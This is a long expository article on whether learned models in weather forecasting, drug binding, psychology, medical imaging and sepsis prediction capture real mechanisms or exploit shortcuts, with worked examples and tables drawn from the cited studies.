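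Forecasters already use learned weather models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites ECMWF's 2025 announcement that its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, had become operational. Another system, WeatherNext Cyclones, has run live since June 2025, and according to its developers' paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have adopted its predictions. Most learned models still need a physics-based system to turn observations into a starting state.

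### Disturbing an average atmosphere

A network could score well by matching today's weather map to similar maps in its training data. To check for this, Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather starting states unlike any in that data. They began with the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than the atmosphere on any real day. They calculated how much the network would change this state in one step and subtracted that change at every step, so that the state would stay constant unless they disturbed it. Then they added local disturbances with well-known effects. Nothing in the training prevents a local disturbance from immediately changing the predicted weather on the other side of the world, and they expected this to happen.

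The effects spread outwards at plausible speeds. In the hardest test, Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure halfway up the atmosphere without the winds that normally accompany one. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and begun to turn, and after six it was flowing around the low, as the Earth's rotation should make it. When they repeated the test on the equator, where the rotation has little of this effect, the wind turned more slowly.

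In another test, researchers placed low-pressure areas of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) deep did not grow, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. When the researchers set the humidity to zero, a disturbance that had become a hurricane in the earlier run decayed. The model responded correctly to this intervention, since hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour. But moist air and hurricanes occur together in the training data, so a network that had learned only this association would probably have produced the same result.

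The remaining tests also gave realistic results. Steady heating in the tropics set off a chain of highs and lows that reached higher latitudes over 20 days, and a disturbance over the North Pacific grew into storms with fronts. Hakim and Masanam compared all the results with theory and earlier studies, but did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The results are good evidence that Pangu-Weather responds roughly correctly to moderate disturbances, but they do not show how accurate the responses are.

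### Storms stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained FourCastNet from scratch after deleting every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed roughly a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they trained other copies on an equally small dataset that kept all of these storms. They ran both versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones with pressures below 970 hPa.

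The control copies forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though they underestimated it. The copies trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a much weaker storm and had no sign of the error. Yet these copies scored about as well as the control copies on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones.

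The networks did better when their training data included similar storms from another region. Sun and colleagues trained some copies without strong cyclones from the western Pacific only, and others without those from the North Atlantic only. Both groups still predicted that such storms would intensify in the region left out, though usually less accurately than copies trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics did not help the networks predict strong tropical cyclones. Many of them had equally low pressure and stayed in the training data throughout, but they grow by a different process. The networks could therefore apply what they had learned about strong tropical cyclones in one region to another, but could not extend what they had learned from weaker tropical cyclones to stronger ones.

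Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, the wind circling a cyclone approximately satisfies

g × slope = V²/r + fV.

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and "slope" is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f depends on latitude. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure. The effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's rotation balance this pull. At 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 40 metres per second at 100 kilometres from the centre requires the surface to rise by about 1.8 metres per kilometre.

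The storms in ERA5 satisfy this law, but those forecast by FourCastNet violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. The copies that forecast Category 5 storms well were no more consistent with the law than those that failed, so consistency with the law cannot explain the difference in accuracy. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same trouble with extrapolation because those models learn in a similar way, but the team tested only FourCastNet.

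### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues studied real extremes instead of deleting any. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond everything seen at that place in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same event. HRES predicted these cases better than all the learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather passed the old record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on their forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data.

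Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 40°C and an 80% chance of reaching 34°C, and the record is 38°C. The average is 35.2°C, so a model with exactly the right odds would not forecast a record, although a single simulation such as HRES might. Testing only on days when a record fell also rewards exaggeration, since a model that forecast 40°C every day would be perfect on those days.

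This objection weakens the evidence for a cap, because a forecast of the average will generally fall further short when the outcome is more extreme. But averaging probably doesn't explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. The gap was widest at short lead times, when there is little uncertainty to average over. HRES also still did better when they compared only cases in which both it and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record.

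Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem. The table gives Wessel and colleagues' results for heat records in 2022. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over IFS, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member of the ensemble |
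|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical adjustment | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned models clearly beat the raw IFS ensemble, and their probabilities were reliable. On average, WeatherNext 2 gave records almost exactly the right probability, whereas about 1.5 times as many records occurred as the IFS forecast. A simple adjustment of the IFS did just as well, so the results in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look.

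The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. The table uses ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When they used data from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better again, by 7% to 10% at that lead time. But about half of the station records were hotter than anything in the learned ensembles.

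Neither study settles whether the models can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in southern Spain, so a network could forecast it by reusing what it had learned about hotter places. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible example, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well and which is the subject of *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. Wessel and colleagues, who studied only temperature and only in 2022, say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. The results do show that any such limits did not make the learned forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones that year.

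### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Cyclones are the clearest example of a model being good at one part of a forecast and poor at another. Chalumeau and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 with the IFS ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of them, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability than IFS did to the places where the storm went. It also located the strongest winds better, but it made them too weak, and the IFS ensemble's peak winds were closer to the reference.

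The weak storms still showed the pattern found in real cyclones, where stronger winds go with lower central pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in WeatherNext 2's forecasts and −0.88 in ECMWF's estimates, even though the network's training had scored each variable separately. This is a looser test than the one FourCastNet failed, because it uses only each storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure, not how the wind varies with distance from the centre.

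The weak winds may come largely from the training data, since ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, and its developers report that it predicts intensity better than specialised high-resolution models. If they are right, learned models can avoid making storms too weak. But the database presumably includes many strong cyclones, so this result would not show that the model can extrapolate.

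According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

The evidence therefore supports trusting the best learned models in familiar weather and, with some care, for local heat records. It supports claims of physical consistency only for particular relationships in particular models. It gives little reason to trust a learned forecast of a storm stronger than any of its type in the training data.

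### Drug molecules in altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule, or ligand, that binds to it. Many drugs are ligands. The issue here is whether a model has captured the forces that hold a ligand in place, whereas the philosophical debate about AlphaFold 2 concerned how proteins fold.

*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that on a common benchmark AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, and 93.2% when given the location of the binding site. However, if the training data include similar proteins with similar ligands in the same pocket, a model could get many of these right by copying the usual position, without representing any forces.

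In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit, then checked whether the models still placed it there. A model that had captured the forces involved in binding should change its prediction, while one that relied on resemblance to known complexes would tend to leave the ligand where it was. They found notable departures from the expected physical behaviour and suggest that the models may have overfitted to their training data.

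The models have to put the ligand somewhere, even if it would not bind at all, and they are trained mostly on structures in which a ligand did bind. This explains why a model might fail to reject a ligand, but not why it would leave the ligand in a pocket that no longer has room for it when it could have put it elsewhere.

Results on unaltered proteins support the same conclusion. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy depended strongly on how similar a case was to the training data, under every definition of success the researchers used. Sometimes a model never produced the right position, and sometimes it did but ranked a wrong one higher. Those ranking errors are further evidence that the models lack a good grasp of the physics, since an accurate estimate of the binding forces could be used to choose between candidates.

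Predicted structures can still be useful in the search for drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier work in which AlphaFold 2's structures were worse than laboratory structures for reproducing known ligand positions, but searches using either kind of structure found similar numbers of new ligands, of similar quality. In such searches, a separate program with scoring rules inspired by physics usually tests how well each ligand fits, so AlphaFold 2 did not have to account for the physics of binding. High benchmark accuracy is a reason to trust co-folding models' predictions about familiar kinds of protein and ligand, but not their predictions about what happens when a chemist changes the binding site, which is a common step in drug research.

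### Centaur and human choices

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments from a written description of the task and the participant's earlier choices. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) calls it a foundation model of human cognition. It was trained on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) reports that it predicts new participants' choices better than established psychological models and also copes with task variations that were not in its training data. Training on human choices also made its internal activity more similar to human brain activity recorded in scans.

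Serre and Pavlick also describe later criticism that, in some cases, Centaur predicted accurately without any information about the task, by using patterns in the sequence of choices. As a hypothetical example, someone who has chosen the left-hand slot machine in eight of the last ten rounds will probably choose it again, so a model could predict well without any information about what the machines pay or the player's goal. Serre and Pavlick call such strategies "fundamentally incompatible with human decision-making".

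The finding shows that a high score in those cases did not require the task description, but not that Centaur ignores the description when it has one. One could test that by changing the instructions, for instance by telling participants to pick the worse machine, and checking whether the predictions change accordingly. Serre and Pavlick also mention critics who found that Centaur's predictions often differ from what people do in well-known experiments. This is more damaging because it concerns the behaviour that Centaur is supposed to predict.

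Psychologists use the two-step task to find out whether people plan. Each first choice usually leads to one of two situations and occasionally to the other, and a second choice may then win a reward. If a player wins after reaching the less likely situation, one who just repeats whatever worked will make the same first choice again, while one who plans will switch, because the other first choice leads to the winning situation more often. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses the result that Centaur reproduces the human mixture of these strategies when it generates choices itself.

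The match is impressive, but it concerns the distribution of strategies, not how anyone arrives at one. Centaur receives a full written record of the session, whereas a person has to remember it. Centaur's predictions of individual choices are also only moderately good. *LAPITHS* gives its average negative log-likelihood as 0.51, so it typically assigned a probability of e^−0.51, or about 0.60, to the choice a person made. Guessing between two options would give 0.50. Some of the shortfall must come from randomness in people's choices, so even a perfect model would not reach 1.

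Pirolli concludes that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He notes that its developers initially presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, but toned down that claim when they published the work in 2025. The criticisms do little to weaken the more modest claim that Centaur predicts choices well in many familiar tasks and in some close variations of them. A researcher could use it to estimate how participants will behave in a planned experiment of a familiar type, but would need other evidence to conclude that people reach their choices the way Centaur does.

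## Medical models re-tested for shortcuts

Centaur sometimes predicted choices without any information about the task, and researchers who re-tested medical models found similar cases. Some networks detected pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital took the X-ray, and some language models answered questions about scans they had never received. The researchers used several kinds of test, and each can miss shortcuts that another would catch.

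### How a shortcut arises

A model can learn a shortcut when two features occur together in the training data and the unintended one is easier to learn. A well-documented early case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so knowing which hospital an image came from was enough to predict the disease fairly well.

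The hospital was also much easier to recognise than the disease. A network trained to name the source of an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of test images from these two hospitals, while a network trained on NIH images to find pneumonia reached an AUC of only 0.750 at NIH. One clue to the source was the metal token that technicians use to mark left and right, which often looked different at each hospital, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

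Training changed the pneumonia networks' weights to reduce their prediction errors. The training objective did not distinguish between improvements based on lung tissue and those based on a metal token.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They then tested each network on held-out images from both hospitals and from a third source, Indiana University's patient network.

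| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. As the rates moved apart, the held-out score rose but the Indiana score did not. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the apparent decline in the last column could be due to chance. In all four sets with unequal rates, the gap between the last two columns is too large to be due to chance, which is strong evidence that the networks used the link between hospital and disease.

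### Testing at another hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, keeping each hospital's natural pneumonia rate. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training. The 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals, since the network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined images.

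The combined score could be so high because the AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without. In nearly three quarters of the possible pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A network could rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospitals, and judging by the published scores, this one ranked almost all of them correctly.

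Despite its large drop, this network still scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained at a single hospital, which dropped less but scored only 0.725 and 0.756 there. The ranking is uncertain with so few cases, but a hospital choosing a model should probably care more about the external score than about the size of the drop.

Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than shortcuts. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, and if outpatients have milder pneumonia, it may be harder to see. The labels differed too, because a Mount Sinai X-ray counted as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

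A model can lose accuracy even at its own institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports on a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. For two groups of patients from the same institution, its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, which included cases from almost a year later. Vaccines, treatments and the virus changed over that period, so the disease may have looked different.

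External validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube can be easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that relied on tubes might do well on any hospital's past X-rays but would miss collapsed lungs in new patients in the emergency department, who have no tube yet.

Shortcuts can also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

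### Altering the features a model may use

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tried to identify the features that COVID-19 detection models use. They copied the approach of several published systems, taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. The 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 images without the disease came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

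The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than a shortcut could explain the loss. Simpler models generalised no better, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The researchers also considered that published images might show unusually clear signs of disease, while the Spanish X-rays, labelled from laboratory tests, might include patients whose lungs looked normal. To test this, they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

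They then searched for the features responsible, using maps that highlight the influential parts of an image and other networks trained to redraw an X-ray from one collection to look like those in the other. Both methods highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. The redrawing networks also made the lungs cloudier or clearer. Cloudy lungs are a real sign of the disease, so networks can learn such signs from this kind of data.

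Finally, DeGrave and colleagues altered the X-rays. When they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one, the predictions moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Because the researchers changed the images directly, these tests showed that the markers and the patient's position affected the predictions.

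Researchers can only alter features they have thought of. A network that ignored the markers could still rely on the patient's sex, or on whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise both at new hospitals, so external validation might not reveal these shortcuts either. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, since half of the performance disappeared on outside data and some of the rest may have come from such shortcuts. However, they did not measure how much each feature contributed.

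### Testing within subgroups

Researchers who suspect that a model relies on a particular marker can group the test cases by that marker and score the model within each group, which is called stratifying. Zech and colleagues did this by scoring their network separately at each hospital. An invented example shows why this works. A laboratory has 1,000 bowel tumours and wants to know from microscope images which of them have a mutation in BRAF, a gene that can affect the choice of treatment. Of these tumours, 200 have microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, and 120 of those 200 have the mutation. Only 40 of the other 800 have the mutation. The model detects MSI perfectly and reports a mutation whenever it finds MSI, using no other information.

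| Group | Tumours | With mutation | Reported as mutated | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 200 | 75% | 90% | 0.83 |
| With MSI | 200 | 120 | 200 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Without MSI | 800 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

The model classifies 880 of the 1,000 tumours correctly, but it gives every tumour in a group the same answer, so its AUC within each group is no better than guessing. Accuracy would not reveal this in the larger group, where mutations are rare and the model classifies 95% of the tumours correctly.

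A 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* applied this kind of test to real systems that predict the biology of a cancer from microscope images. According to a University of Warwick press release about the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, many such systems may use visual shortcuts, and some may currently be too unreliable for patient care. The researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. The models often had high overall accuracy, but were less accurate for high-grade breast cancers and tumours with microsatellite instability. Tumour grade alone, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look, nearly matched the models' performance.

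A lower score within a subgroup is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it may seem. High-grade tumours resemble one another more than tumours in general do, so even a model that used the right signs would probably distinguish them less accurately. A fall to chance, as in the invented example, would be much stronger evidence if the subgroup contained enough cases to measure it.

Stratifying by one marker also does not rule out other shortcuts. A model could do equally well on low-grade and high-grade tumours and still rely on differences between scanners, because microscope images can reveal which laboratory prepared a slide and which scanner recorded it. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures how strongly pathology models respond to laboratory and scanner differences.

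### Removing the image

A more drastic test is to take away the input the model is supposed to use. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models that accept images the questions from six benchmarks without the accompanying pictures or videos. The models were all from 2025 and included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average they kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. In a separate test, also without images, models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis, Gemini 3 Pro often reported serious disease. The researchers call these invented images "mirages".

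The wording of a question can reveal part of the answer. For example, asking where the fracture is implies that there is one. To test how much such clues could help a model, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without any images. On held-out questions, it beat all the large models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison is not a good measure of their skill. But the result shows that a model could get the top score on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray.

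The 70% to 80% figure exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scored 75% on yes-or-no questions with images, and 50% without them by guessing at random, would have "kept" two thirds of its accuracy. The table corrects for this, using Asadi and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks. Its last column takes how far the model scored above chance without images and divides it by how far it scored above chance with them.

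| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Random guessing | Share of the improvement over guessing kept without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 45% |

So about half of GPT-5.1's above-chance accuracy required no image, which is still a serious flaw in the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro lost more on these three benchmarks, keeping only 47% to 55% of its accuracy even before correcting for guessing.

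Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that a model that scores highly without images may still use them when it has them. One of their results suggests that models do so in some subjects. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, then tested the same models on the remaining questions with the images restored. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, all of which it had got wrong without the image. Random variation between runs could explain some of these correct answers, but probably not most of them.

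On the microscopy benchmark, the three models scored 15% to 23% after the same filtering, close to the 20% expected from guessing. These scores may not mean that the microscope images hardly helped, because the filter also removes questions that a model happened to guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions, so the filter would discard about half of even a perfect benchmark. It also disproportionately keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which makes the remaining questions unusually hard.

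The way an auditor removes the image also affects measured accuracy. GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it behaves as if an image were there. The instruction may also have made it more cautious. Either way, a developer who screens questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image.

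A later paper, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), tested five models in ten domains and found that access to the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. It argues that standard training allows models to ignore the image, because a model that does so can fit the training data almost as well as one that uses it. When both fit about equally well, more data from the same source cannot distinguish them. Training data also never include a missing or mismatched image, so nothing in training teaches a model to say that it cannot see one.

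### Checking the data before training

Developers can look for possible shortcuts before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method that gives each recorded attribute of a dataset two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer, and detectability measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the image or other input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both, since a model cannot exploit an attribute it cannot detect.

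Utility is based on mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y that comes from knowing the attribute A:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin. Suppose half of a set of skin images show cancer, and two cameras each took half of the set. If 80% of the first camera's images and 20% of the second's show cancer, knowing which camera took an image reduces the entropy of the diagnosis from 1 bit to 0.72, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the percentages were 63% and 37%, the mutual information would be about 0.05 bits.

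Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, where the task was to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones. They adjusted the scores for the number of categories in each attribute.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
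| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions posed the greatest risk, probably because they reveal the camera or clinic. The networks could recognise the original dimensions even though the researchers had resized every image to the same shape. An audit that checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed these two attributes.

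To estimate how much harm a shortcut of a given utility could cause, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis. They then tested the networks on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. For a mark with about the same utility as the year or the dimensions, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the artificial mark was perfectly visible and a real clinic is unlikely to have cameras that completely reverse the old pattern.

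The method can only assess recorded attributes. If Mount Sinai's data had no entry for the department, the scanner or the reversed colours, G-AUDIT could not have flagged them. It also identifies shortcuts that a model could use, and a particular model may not use them, though there is some evidence that models often do. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, compared that version's warnings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and reports that it reliably identified artefacts that were almost impossible to see.

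Some shortcuts do not depend on a recorded attribute. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks built to detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others better than chance, that property is a possible shortcut. Networks of this kind could do so on COVIDx, an early public dataset put together by computer scientists, but not on three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts based on properties that were not tested.

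### When a correlated feature is legitimate evidence

An attribute can score high on both utility and detectability without being a shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues note that features causally relevant to the task are useful, and that experts have to decide which features qualify. "Causally relevant" has to include effects of the disease as well as causes, because a cloudy patch on an X-ray is a result of pneumonia and good evidence of it. Even this broader meaning leaves harder cases unresolved, because they depend on what a doctor will do with the prediction.

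The hospital in Zech and colleagues' study is one of these. A doctor should suspect pneumonia more readily at a hospital where a third of chest X-rays show it than at one where 1% do, and a model that raised its estimates at the first hospital would be better calibrated there. But knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor there decide which of today's patients has pneumonia, because they are all at the same hospital. A model's use of the hospital would also mislead anyone who used the score to compare the model with a radiologist.

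Signs of treatment raise a different problem. In records from 34,386 intensive care patients, Drenkow and colleagues found that networks could easily detect the use of a ventilator or of drugs that raise blood pressure. Because doctors give these treatments to the sickest patients, they are reasonable evidence for estimating how many patients on a ward will die, but a poor guide to who needs them, for much the same reason that the asthma rule was a poor guide to who could go home.

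A model can legitimately use tumour grade to predict a mutation, because grade is a real biological feature of the tumour, but a pathologist usually knows the grade already. If grade alone predicts the mutation nearly as well as the model does, the model adds little, and its overall accuracy makes it look more useful than it is.

Using the invented BRAF model to choose a drug that works only on tumours with the mutation would be dangerous, because 80 patients without the mutation would be recommended the drug and 40 with it would miss out. The model could still help a laboratory that can afford only 200 genetic tests. Testing the 200 tumours it flags would find 120 of the 160 mutations, whereas testing 200 at random would find about 32. MSI is legitimate evidence for that purpose, as long as MSI and the mutation continue to occur together in the laboratory's own patients.

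## Evidence from deployed systems and clinical trials

When a hospital starts using a model, evaluators can compare its predictions with what happens to new patients, and a trial can show whether those patients do better because of it. Some widely used models that did well in development have predicted poorly in hospitals. At least one AI system has done well in a large trial, although the trial did not examine how the system reaches its results.

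### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software covers about half of American patients, released a model that repeatedly estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the model's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

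*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an AUC of only 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, and the patient developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so only about one alert in eight was correct. Alerts are most useful before doctors have acted, but the model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

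Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The timing of predictions probably matters more. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults that calculated the AUC for predictions made at different stages.

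| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection, and the model's inputs included antibiotics. The model could therefore score well late in a stay by detecting that doctors already suspected an infection. Before doctors suspected one, it did little better than guessing. Testing it on held-out patients from the same records would not have revealed this shortcut, just as such testing did not reveal the asthma rule.

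The model was a logistic regression, a relatively simple method, and Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). An administrator who saw antibiotics in the formula could have suspected the problem, but only the test by stage showed how much of the score depended on timing.

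Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of several hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

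Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, adapts to each hospital's records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate blood test, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The new version is harder to interpret than a logistic regression, but it depends much less on what doctors already suspect.

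It still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The researchers also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

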